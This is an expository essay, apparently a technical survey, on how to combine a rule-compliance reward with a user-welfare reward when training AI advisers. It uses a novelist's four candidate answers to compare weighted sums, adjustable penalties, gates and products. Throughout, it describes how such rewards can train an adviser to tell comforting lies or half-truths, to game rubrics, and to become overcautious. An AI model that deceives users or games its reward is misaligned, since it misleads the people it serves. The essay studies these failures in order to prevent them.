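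People can also rate advice highly when it has no effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser or another person, or after receiving no advice. People judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, yet donations did not differ between the three conditions. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the most popular replies on Reddit, but their rankings are evidence of the text's quality, not of what happened to anyone who took the advice. Developers still use reactions as a reward because they are easy to collect, as in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which predicts whether a user will respond with a "Love" reaction.

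### Three substitutes for waiting

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to bring long-term welfare into training without relying on approval. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting her to see another person's side, or giving emotional support without endorsing what she plans to do. A grader can check these markers immediately. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which offers some support for the second marker.

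Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that markers still need testing against real outcomes. Until then, W is another rubric, and a model can learn to satisfy it without improving those outcomes, for instance by ending every answer with "How might your husband see this?" A developer may also mistake R and W for independent checks when the same kind of grader, with the same blind spots, produces both.

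A method that takes more work is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and to reward each answer by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the predicted W is 0.50 before the adviser's first answer, 0.42 after it and 0.60 after the second answer. The first answer earns −0.08 and the second +0.18. Weeks later the novelist reports an actual W of 0.55, and the software adds a correction of −0.05, the actual outcome minus the last prediction. The total reward is then 0.05, the actual outcome minus the first prediction.

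This technique is called potential-based shaping. The adviser cannot change the opening prediction, so the way of advising that earns the most reward is still the one with the best actual outcomes, even if some later predictions are wrong. The predictions only help assign credit, and the developer cannot use them to decide which outcome was worth pursuing, as Anderson and colleagues stress. The guarantee also holds only if the developer keeps collecting actual outcomes. If the developer stops sending questionnaires and treats the last prediction as W, the adviser can gain reward by exploiting the predictor's mistakes.

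Those mistakes may be serious. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested reward models on six-session counselling. Each test paired a counsellor's original reply with one that a language model had written to contain a subtle flaw, such as not listening or devaluing the client. Three licensed practitioners checked a sample of 200 pairs and preferred the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so trained people could see the differences. The researchers found substantial weaknesses in the reward models' consistency and robustness. The correct answer was always the counsellor's reply, regardless of how the client fared, so even a perfect score would only mean that a model recognizes professional practice.

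The substitute that takes the most work is to compare whole conversations and give a higher rank to those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. The developer doesn't have to divide credit among individual answers, but does have to collect outcomes over weeks or months. This method also has the coin-toss problem, since the difference between two users' regret may have little to do with the advice they received.

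### Noise, privacy and paternalism

Critics might object that follow-ups are too noisy and intrusive to train on. Anderson and colleagues accept that the measurements are difficult, but reply that developers already optimize for engagement and retention, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. They propose opt-in follow-ups that collect as little data as possible, used first for evaluation and later for training if they prove valid.

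This is a fair reply to anyone who defends engagement as a reward, but it does not make the measurements less noisy, and opting in may add a bias. Luettgau and colleagues kept 95% of their participants by paying them at least £18 an hour for the second session. Ordinary chatbot users aren't paid to reply, and those who do may be unusually pleased, unusually angry or have time to spare. The privacy safeguards can also reduce accuracy, because a developer who knows more about the rest of someone's life can better separate the effect of advice from everything else.

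The other objection is paternalism. Training for well-being requires some view of what a good life is, and an adviser that pushes users towards it could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues answer that the mode should be optional and its aims public. Users would choose a role for the adviser, such as a coach that challenges them or a "concierge" that does what they ask, and could overrule it at any time. They concede that defaults and wording would still steer people. The most direct way to respect this concern in W may be to let the novelist name the outcome herself, for example that she is still writing in two years. Scores would then be harder to compare between users, and she might change her mind about the goal, possibly because of the advice.

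### What existing systems learn from

No coaching or therapy system from 2025 or 2026 appears to have learned from measured changes in its users' lives, though companies disclose so little about training that one may exist. The closest commercial case is Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), the company trained Ash on therapy data and clinician-written responses, and continues to improve it with reinforcement learning from user interactions. HIT Consultant (2025) also says that Ash adapts to each user based on "signals". Neither report establishes that the training or adaptation uses later improvements in users' mental health.

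Published research systems mostly base rewards on the text of the model's replies. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) trained a model for mental health support with rewards for fluency, correct prediction of emotion and similarity in meaning. It used several rewards partly because a model can exploit any single one by writing replies that score well but are clinically meaningless. The trials of Therabot and Flourish measured outcomes, but used them to evaluate existing systems rather than to train them.

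Researchers are getting better at collecting the data that such training would need. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalized models affect people over time by having 992 participants seek advice from language models every day for five days. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for methods that track users' thinking and well-being over long periods and produce targets that developers can optimize.

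## Adding the two scores with weights, fixed or self-adjusting

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results:

$$r = w_R\,R + w_W\,W$$

This is a weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, the novelist's four answers receive these totals:

| Rule weight | Welfare weight | A, blunt truth | B, truth with a plan | C, half-truth | D, comforting lie |
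|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.73 | **0.78** | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | **0.75** | **0.75** | 0.575 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.72 | **0.76** | 0.65 |

With a rule weight of 0.6, the truth with a plan (B) wins. With 0.4, the half-truth wins, and at 0.5 they tie. The answers are the same in each row, and only the exchange rate differs. This rate, w_R divided by w_W, is the amount of welfare score that makes up for one unit of lost rule grade. The half-truth has 0.20 less rule grade than B and 0.20 more welfare. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the exchange rate is 1.5, so the half-truth would need 0.30 more welfare than B to tie. At a rate of 0.67, it would need only about 0.13 more. In training, a score's influence also depends on how widely it varies between answers.

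The blunt truth wins if the rule weight is above 0.8, and the comforting lie wins if it is below about 0.23. A developer who wants B can therefore choose any weight between 0.5 and 0.8, but that range applies only to this message. Suppose another user asks whether his late father had forgiven him, and a half-truth would raise his welfare score by 0.40 while lowering the rule grade by the same 0.20. The half-truth would then win at any rule weight below about 0.67. An adviser trained with a weight of 0.6 would learn to mislead the grieving son, even though it would be honest with the novelist. Developers can try several weights, as Meta did with a reward for predicted user reactions, but each weight still applies to every user.

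Some good answers can't get the highest weighted score at any weight. If B's welfare score were 0.45 instead of 0.60, B would still be better than A on welfare and better than C on honesty. Yet A would win at every rule weight above about 0.62, C between about 0.23 and 0.62, and D below that. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) explain in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that trying every possible weight finds only the options on the convex hull, the outer edge of what is achievable. With the lower welfare score, B would lie inside the hull, but a filter with a pass mark of 0.8 would still select it.

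One published system comes fairly close to adding R and W. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose strategies for supporting people in distress. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms: improvement in symptoms, agreement with the rules of cognitive behavioural therapy, and safety. If the person is at high risk, for example of suicide, any strategy outside an approved set incurs a fixed penalty. The researchers report far fewer missed high-risk cases, but they explicitly don't claim a strict safety guarantee. Training used simulated people, and a language model judged whether their symptoms improved. The experiment therefore shows how to build such a reward, but it didn't measure the effects on real people.

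### How the KL penalty changes the result

In the table, we assume that training picks the answer with the highest total. With a KL penalty, training ideally multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the same formula for a reward that adds several weighted scores. The rescaling cancels out in the ratio of the probabilities of two answers to the same message.

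Take a rule that an answer either keeps (R = 1) or breaks (R = 0), and let ΔW be the welfare advantage of breaking it. The violating answer loses w_R on the rule and gains w_W·ΔW on welfare. Its odds against the compliant answer are therefore

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{reference odds} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{w_W\,\Delta W - w_R}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model breaks the rule 1% of the time. Let w_R be 1, w_W be 0.5 and β be 0.1, and let W come from a model whose scores have no upper limit.

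| Welfare advantage of the violation (ΔW) | Exponent | Odds after training | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.00007 | 0.007% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 60% |

The switch comes where ΔW equals the exchange rate w_R/w_W, here 2. Training makes the violation rarer than in the reference model when ΔW is below that point, and more common when it is above. The KL penalty affects how sharp the switch is, but not where it comes. With β at 0.5, a welfare advantage of 3 would raise the share of violations to only about 2.7%.

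In this idealized case, the formula implies that training on R alone would reduce the odds of a violation to about 0.0000005. Adding the welfare score when ΔW is 1 raises them about 150-fold, to 0.00007. Compliance therefore erodes somewhat whenever breaking the rule raises the welfare score. When honesty serves the user better, ΔW is negative and the welfare score strengthens compliance.

An overall violation rate can hide this effect. Suppose that in 98 of every 100 conversations ΔW is 1, and in the other two it is 3. Training then raises the overall violation rate only from 1% to about 1.2%. But nearly all violations now occur in the two conversations where breaking the rule raises the welfare score most, and each of those users has a 60% chance of receiving a violating answer.

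Real training only approximates these numbers. Li and colleagues point out that a neural network may be unable to reach the exact optimum. The calculation also assumes that the grader recognizes every violation.

### When a large weight is enough

An obvious remedy is to make the rule weight so large that no gain in welfare can outweigh it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues worked out when this is possible for agents that learn by trial and error, and they call their solution an ethical embedding. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines it as a way of adding an agent's own objective and an ethical objective so that every policy with the highest total also has the highest possible ethical value. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) derives a simpler version from their theorem, which is that some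 finite weight is large enough if at least one ethical policy exists.

The reason is easiest to see with a short list of options. Let M be the largest welfare gain that any option offers over the most compliant one, and let δ be the smallest drop in rule grade from the most compliant option to any less compliant one. The most compliant option then has the highest combined score at any exchange rate above M/δ. For a pass-or-fail rule and a welfare score between 0 and 1, M is at most 1 and δ is 1, so any exchange rate above 1 is enough.

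With finer grades, a large weight on R favours the blunt truth over the truth with a plan, as training on R alone does. Adding the plan lowers the rule grade by 0.05 and raises welfare by 0.20, so the blunt truth scores higher whenever a point of rule grade counts for more than 4 points of welfare. A developer could avoid this by giving both answers the same passing grade.

The guarantee fails if W has no upper limit, because a large enough welfare gain can outweigh any finite weight on the rule grade. It also fails if differences in rule grade can be arbitrarily small, as when the grade is based on a language model's probabilities. Rounding grades to the nearest hundredth sets a minimum difference, but if W lies between 0 and 1, the developer may then need a weight of 100, and welfare would hardly count.

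With a KL penalty, even a sufficient rule weight leaves some chance of a violation. Given the earlier reference odds and settings, and a welfare advantage of at most 1, a rule weight of about 1.42 lowers the odds of a violation to one in a million, but no finite weight lowers them to zero. The theorem also requires that a compliant option exist, and there may be none when two rules conflict.

Deciding which score to protect is a philosophical difficulty as well. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues intend all the values in their framework to be ethical, including a "value of achievement" that represents the agent's individual objective. An adviser's concern for welfare is surely ethical too. A consequentialist could use the same mathematics to protect W and let R break ties.

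### Setting a limit and letting the penalty adjust

Developers rarely know how much welfare a lie will seem to bring, so they have trouble choosing a weight in advance. They may find it easier to say how many violations they would tolerate. With an adjustable penalty, they set that limit, d, and the penalty weight, λ, is adjusted during training. The aim is to maximize average welfare while keeping the average violation rate, V, at or below d. In mathematics, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

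*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out a procedure for language models. Adapted to an adviser, it has five steps:

1. Choose the limit d and start with λ at zero.
2. Have the model write several answers to each message in a batch, and score each answer for welfare and for violations.
3. Compare the batch's violation rate with the limit, and change the penalty to max(0, λ + η(V − d)), where η sets the size of the change.
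4. Rate each answer against the others on each score, and subtract λ times the violation rating from the welfare rating.
5. Make the answers with higher combined ratings more likely, and return to step 2 with the new model.

Suppose the limit is 2%, η is 5 and λ has reached 1.00. If 6% of the next batch breaks the rule, λ rises by 5 × 0.04, to 1.20. If the rate is 3% in the following batch, λ rises to 1.25, and if it is 1% in the one after that, λ falls back to 1.20. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), lowering λ once the model meets a limit lets training concentrate on the reward and on any other limits that still need attention.

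*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". At any given moment, the reward is still a weighted sum, so the odds formula applies with λ in place of w_R and a welfare weight of 1. The developer sets the limit on violations, and training finds λ. Since λ falls whenever violations are below the limit, a model that can increase welfare by lying will tend to lie as much as the limit allows, and to do so where lies increase welfare most.

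The limit itself needs a justification. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained tutoring systems to keep students engaged while limiting problems such as poor progress. They set each limit as a fraction of the level that a system without limits would reach. This makes limits comparable between settings, but it would be a poor way to set a standard of honesty. If an adviser trained on welfare alone lied in 30% of its answers, a limit of half that rate would still permit lies in 15%. Their system raised students' average gain in mastery by 18.3% on data from one learning platform and 54.0% on data from another. However, it also blocked lessons whose prerequisites the student had not mastered, so these improvements can't be attributed to the limits alone.

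Some methods start from a limit but keep the penalty fixed. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose examples that make a language model use an updated fact while leaving related facts alone. An earlier system, rewarded only for successful updates, tended to discard the examples that protected related facts. The researchers added fixed penalties, and the share of related facts that survived rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, while the share of successful updates rose from 87.1% to 91.1%. The new system could also choose from more kinds of examples, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that fixed penalties don't solve the original problem of staying within a limit.

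### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added adjustable penalties to training on human feedback. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. Paid raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed more often on these separate rankings (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness) than on a single overall judgement (61.65%).

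The researchers used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model gives harmful answers a score above zero and harmless ones a score below zero. The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but standard training cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. The penalty rose or fell with a moving average of the cost. The limit was zero in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left a margin of safety.

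After three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model much more helpful than the original. But each round also added new labels, and the later rounds included prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so the penalty was not the only cause of the improvement.

The researchers tested the penalty more directly by comparing the first round with training at seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the results. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable penalty. This is good evidence that adjusting a weight can work better than guessing a fixed one.

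It is weaker evidence about an adviser trained on R and W. Raters judged how helpful each answer was, but nobody followed up on how the answers affected anyone's life. The model was also trained only on single replies. Most of the harm categories cover matters such as violence, crime and discrimination. One covers non-violent unethical conduct, including lying, but the overall share of harmful answers doesn't show whether the model became less likely to tell users comforting lies.

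### Who pays for the average

An AI adviser can meet a required average rule grade while deceiving some users, because high grades for honest answers offset low grades for lies. For example, if a developer requires an average of 0.80, four blunt truths graded 0.95 and one comforting lie graded 0.20 meet the requirement exactly.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make it safer.

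Their remedy is to count only the excess. An answer's penalty depends on its cost if that is above zero, and an answer with a cost below zero earns no credit. In the example with the pass mark of 0.80, the lie would count as 0.60 below the mark and the four honest answers as zero, so they could no longer offset it. The penalty weight rises as long as any violations remain and never falls, though the researchers cap it. They compared this method with Safe RLHF on two small models:

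| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | Excess cost only | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Excess cost only | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The third row shows the problem with averages most clearly. Its average cost is well below zero, yet the cost model rates nearly a quarter of the answers unsafe. Counting only the excess did better in every comparison, but even then GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. GPT-4 and the cost model mostly judged different prompts, but the cost model also supplied the training signal, which is a reason to trust its figures less.

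Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Craftax, a survival video game. One of their rules forbids killing harmless animals, which are an easy source of food. Without a penalty, the agent killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes. They then compared a fixed weight, an adjustable penalty with an average limit of half a kill per episode, and a reward that counts the game score only while the current episode has no more than one kill.

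| Training | Average game score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Adjustable penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit within each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

All the methods lay along the same trade-off curve between average score and average violations, but they differed in how they spread the violations across episodes. The gap between the adjustable penalty and the limit within each episode was small for this rule. It was much larger for a rule against cutting too much wood, where 55% of episodes had more than one violation under the adjustable penalty, compared with 10% under the limit. These results come from a game in which software can count violations directly, with only three training runs per setting, and one run under the wood rule collapsed. Even so, the comparison suggests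 that a developer should measure violations for each user as well as across all answers. Singh and colleagues accept averages for something like a power budget, where saving electricity today makes up for using more tomorrow, but being honest with one user doesn't make up for deceiving another.

Other researchers have also replaced the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

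### Penalties that keep swinging

An adjustable penalty can also miss its limit because it reacts late. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how a penalty that changes too slowly lets the model break the rule, while one that changes too aggressively makes the model overcautious. An overcautious adviser might refuse to discuss the novelist's prospects at all. The penalty then falls, the model starts to take more risks, and the cycle can repeat. One remedy, borrowed from engineering controllers, is to adjust the penalty based on the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, as well as its accumulated total.

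Li and colleagues explain why the swings may not die out by themselves. They use a simple game in which one player tries to raise a number and the other tries to lower it, much as the model and the penalty pull against each other. With ordinary updates, the players circle the solution and move slowly outwards. If each player controls one variable and the step size is 0.1, after 100 updates they are about 64% further from the solution than they started. The average of their positions can still be close to the solution.

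That average is little help to users, who talk to one version of the model, usually the last. If the violation rate swings between 0% and 4% during training, its average may be 2%, but the final model could be at 4%. Li and colleagues propose updating both the model and the penalty using a prediction of the next update, which damps the circling. They prove that the last version then reaches the optimum if the policy can take any form, and that it comes close for a real neural network, with the gap depending on the errors in training. Their proof assumes that some policy can satisfy the limits with room to spare, which is impossible when the limit is zero violations.

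*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) shows how large the problem can be in a control task without a language model. A standard adjustable-penalty method met the task's final constraint at a sustained rate of 27.4%. A new method achieved 75.4%, though its success rate also fluctuated late in training. Its multiplier stayed near the maximum throughout, so it acted much like a fixed weight. A developer who sees this in an adviser's training should check whether the limit is achievable and measure violations in the exact version that users will receive.

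### The price of honesty

A deontologist may object that any exchange rate between welfare and rule compliance allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a lie. If 1.5 units of welfare make up for one unit of rule grade, a lie that produces enough welfare raises the total score. An adjustable penalty still trades one for the other, at a rate set during training.

A defender of weights can reply that every finite training budget also involves a trade-off between preventing lies and saving money. A developer could always pay for more expert labels, more searches for false passes or more training on rare cases. When the developer stops spending, it accepts the lies that further work would have prevented. A written weight at least makes the trade-off visible, so other people can criticize it.

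The reply is right that no affordable method eliminates every lie. But a developer with a limited budget only fails to prevent some lies, whereas a weighted sum rewards some lies because they raise the welfare score, and so trains the model to tell them. Many deontologists think it is worse to bring about a wrong than to fail to prevent one. Under a weighted sum, the users most likely to be deceived are also those whom a lie would comfort most. A consequentialist might accept this on the grounds that they also benefit most, but that defence depends on W measuring a real benefit and not just the good mood of flattered users.

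## Checking the rules first: gates, products and strict priority

A weighted sum lets a big enough gain in welfare make up for a lie, unless the rule weight is very large. To prevent this, a developer can make the effect of the welfare score (W) depend on the rule grade (R). A gate counts W only if R reaches a pass mark. A product multiplies W by R, so a poor rule grade shrinks the reward for any welfare the answer brings. Strict priority ranks answers by R and uses W only to break exact ties.

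With a pass mark of 0.8, the novelist's four answers come out as follows:

| Answer | R | W | Gate | Product | Rank under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | **1** |
| B, truth with a plan | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.54 | 2 |
| C, half-truth | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | **0.56** | 3 |
| D, comforting lie | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.19 | 4 |

The gate selects the truth with a plan, while the product selects the half-truth by a small margin. Strict priority selects the blunt truth regardless of the welfare scores.

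The gate probably comes closest of the three to what deontologists believe. It requires compliance but, unlike strict priority, doesn't maximize it. A product allows a little deception if it helps enough, and deontologists object to that trade.

### Near the pass mark

A gate stops rewarding compliance once an answer passes. Suppose the model finds a fifth answer that mentions the poor odds but buries them in praise, with R at 0.81 and W at 0.75. This answer would beat the one that tells the truth and offers a plan. Where welfare rises as compliance falls, training therefore tends to push R down towards the pass mark. If training on R alone would have kept it near 0.95, the drop can lead to more true violations, which counts as erosion even though every answer passes. A developer should set the pass mark at a grade they would accept for every answer.

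Gates can also slow learning at the start of training. Training usually relies on each answer's group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for all answers to the same message, usually divided by the spread of those rewards. If every answer in a group fails the gate, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. For example, if 5% of a model's early answers pass, independently of one another, about 66% of eight-answer groups will contain no passing answer.

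Partial credit for failing answers solves this:

$$r = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 1 + W & \text{if } R \ge 0.8 \end{cases}$$

The plain gate treats four answers with rule grades of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 alike. Partial credit makes the 0.7 answer more likely, which moves the model towards the pass mark. The added 1 keeps every passing answer ahead of every failing one, as long as W is never negative. The novelist's answers now earn 1.40, 1.60, 0.70 and 0.20. The half-truth earns some credit, but less than the group's average of 0.975, so training still makes it less likely.

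*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) offers some evidence for graded credit. The researchers trained chatbots to resist harmful requests, using as the reward a judge's probability that an answer was safe. On one Qwen model, this cut the success rate of attacks to about a fifth of its starting level. Converting the same probability to a pass or fail weakened the effect. Training on safety alone made the answers less helpful. When the researchers added a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, in three of four runs attacks succeeded no more often than under safety training alone. This is mildly reassuring about whether a second reward erodes safety, but that reward was for helpfulness rather than welfare, and it didn't apply to the prompts where the two aims conflict most.

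A fixed bonus for passing is another way to separate honest answers from lies. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes a reward that trains a model to stop mentioning certain material. An answer that mentions the material earns 0. Any other answer earns 0.4, plus up to 0.6 depending on a classifier's confidence that the answer isn't a refusal. For an adviser, the equivalent reward for an answer that passes would be 0.4 + 0.6W. An honest answer with a welfare score of zero would then earn 0.4, whereas under the plain gate it would earn 0, the same as a lie.

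The researchers also rounded the classifier's score to two decimal places. Without rounding, a meaningless difference in the third decimal could change which answers training favoured, and the same could happen with predictions of W.

### Gating each essential rule

A gate on the average rule grade can let through an answer that breaks an important rule. With slightly different rubric weights, it would let through the half-truth. Several systems from 2026 avoid this problem by checking essential criteria separately.

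*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two essential criteria score between 0.5 and 1. If all three criteria in the novelist's rubric were essential, the half-truth would get no reward however the criteria were weighted, because it scores zero on omission. The truth with a plan would pass, since its only partial score is the 0.5 for leaving the decision to her. A second partial score would reduce its reward to zero, which may be too strict for advice.

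*CARE* (2026) has a similar veto for tricks that a model uses to raise its score:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n$$

Each s is 1 if the answer avoids a particular trick and 0 if it doesn't, so a single trick reduces the reward to zero. If a developer noticed, for instance, that the adviser had started to hide bad news in its last sentence, they could add an s for that trick.

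*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer method that Meituan used to train its LongCat-Flash model. For writing tasks, failing an essential criterion reduces the rubric score to zero. When the rubric score is below 0.5, it also caps the score for general appeal. Suppose a developer applied this cap to W for answers with R below 0.8, then added the two scores. The half-truth's welfare score would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, and its total from 1.50 to 1.40. The truth with a plan would still total 1.50, so it would win instead of tying as it did under a plain sum. The published experiments compared ways of putting rewards on a common scale, so they offer no separate evidence that the cap works.

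Strict requirements can be hard to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a fixed reward per criterion lets models collect easy points instead of meeting the criterion that matters. The researchers group related criteria and aim to reward a group only when all of its criteria are met. If the criteria succeed independently, the benefit of improving on one is proportional to the chance that the others are met. In a group of three, improving on one criterion earns 81% of the full benefit if the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 1% if it meets each 10% of the time. This discourages collecting easy points but gives a weak model little reason to improve on any single criterion, so partial credit would help here too.

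The developer also has to decide when each rule applies. If the novelist asks for a blurb for her back cover, the adviser can leave out the odds of making a living without being dishonest. Zhou and colleagues argue that a system must work out from the context which constraints are active before it optimizes anything. A gate that applies every rule to every message will reject good answers, and one that misses a relevant rule will let breaches of that rule through.

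### Llama 2's switch

Meta combined two rewards with a threshold when it trained its chat models in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), one reward model scored each answer for safety and another scored it for helpfulness. The software then used only one of the scores:

$$r = \begin{cases} \text{safety} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or safety} < 0.15 \\ \text{helpfulness} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

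Meta later rescaled the results without changing their order, and added a KL penalty. Suppose a developer used R in place of safety and W in place of helpfulness. If the novelist's message had no tag, all four answers would clear the 0.15 threshold on R, and the comforting lie would win with a W of 0.95. If the message had a tag, welfare would not count and the blunt truth would win. An adviser would need a much higher threshold, or tags on most personal questions.

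Meta reports that, on its own safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. An unsafe answer above the threshold earned its full helpfulness score if the prompt was untagged, so the tags were an important part of the protection.

The switch also gives no bonus for passing. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer to the same untagged prompt earns only 0.10 if its helpfulness score is 0.10. Passing answers would rank above failing ones if every passing answer started from at least 0.15.

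### When zero beats honest bad news

The problem is worse when W can be negative, as it often will be if W measures the change in a person's well-being. Suppose a user asks whether his symptoms could be serious. An honest answer lowers his welfare score to −0.3, while a false reassurance fails the gate and scores zero. Zero is higher than −0.3, so the gate makes the lie more likely.

Partial credit may not prevent this. If W runs from −1 to 1, the honest answer earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a failing answer with a rule grade of 0.79 earns more. To make every passing answer earn more than any failing one, the developer needs to either rescale W to run from 0 to 1 or add at least 2 to passing answers.

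A developer can also create the problem by processing the scores in the wrong order. Suppose the software subtracts the group's average welfare, 0.6875 for the novelist's answers, before it applies the gate. The blunt truth then scores −0.29 and the truth with a plan scores −0.09, while the half-truth and the lie fail the gate and score zero. Both dishonest answers rank above both honest ones, though every original welfare score was positive. Applying the gate first and then subtracting the average avoids this.

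*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) shows that small deductions can have a similar effect. The researchers trained a model to give financial recommendations to businesses, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. A recommendation scored zero if following it would do the business significant harm. Otherwise, its score was the share of ten quality criteria that it met. The software then deducted up to 0.2 for overlong reasoning. A safe recommendation that met one criterion could therefore score −0.1 after very long reasoning, below the zero for an unsafe recommendation with short reasoning. This can happen only when the safe recommendation meets at most one criterion, so it may have made little difference in practice.

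Giving failures a negative score helps only if that score is lower than any other run can get. *RUBAS* gives −0.5 to any run in which an agent doesn't finish its answer, but it also deducts 0.6 from a finished run if the written reasoning is blank. Such a run ranks below an unfinished one if it earns less than 0.1 from the rubric.

Multiplying the rule grade by the outcome score can also favor a lie when the outcome is bad. If the honest answer about the symptoms has a rule grade of 0.95 and an outcome score of −0.3, its product is −0.285. A lie with a rule grade of 0.20 and the same outcome score gets −0.06. The lie doesn't help the user, but it scores higher because its low rule grade shrinks the loss.

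In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in training a simulated four-legged robot. Their method multiplies the reward by a factor that falls towards zero as the robot breaks its safety limits more seriously. If the reward includes a penalty for using too much power, breaking a limit shrinks that penalty too. Violations often involve forceful movements that use more power, so the penalty for wasting power would be weakest just when the robot was behaving unsafely. The researchers replaced each penalty with a bonus for the desired behaviour. The bonus for saving power, for example, is largest at zero power use and never falls below zero. An adviser's developer could similarly rescale W to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

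### What a product trades away

A product allows trades between honesty and welfare even when both scores are positive. Going from the truth with a plan to the half-truth lowers R by 22%, from 0.90 to 0.70, and raises W by 33%, from 0.60 to 0.80. The product rises because the proportional gain in welfare outweighs the loss in compliance.

If neither score exceeds 1, the product can't exceed the rule grade. So no answer with R below 0.54 can beat the truth with a plan, however high its welfare score. This protection weakens when the best honest answer has a low welfare score. If that answer had a rule grade of 0.90 and a welfare score of only 0.20, its product would be 0.18, and the comforting lie would win with 0.19.

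A developer can make the product stricter by raising R to a power k:

$$r = R^{k} \times W$$

For the novelist, the half-truth scores highest if k is below about 1.15, the truth with a plan if k is between about 1.15 and about 7.5, and the blunt truth if k is higher. The right value of k depends on the message, as the right weights in a sum do.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests using a reward that multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, one of these earlier models, gave full technical details when asked neutrally about igniting fireworks material, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

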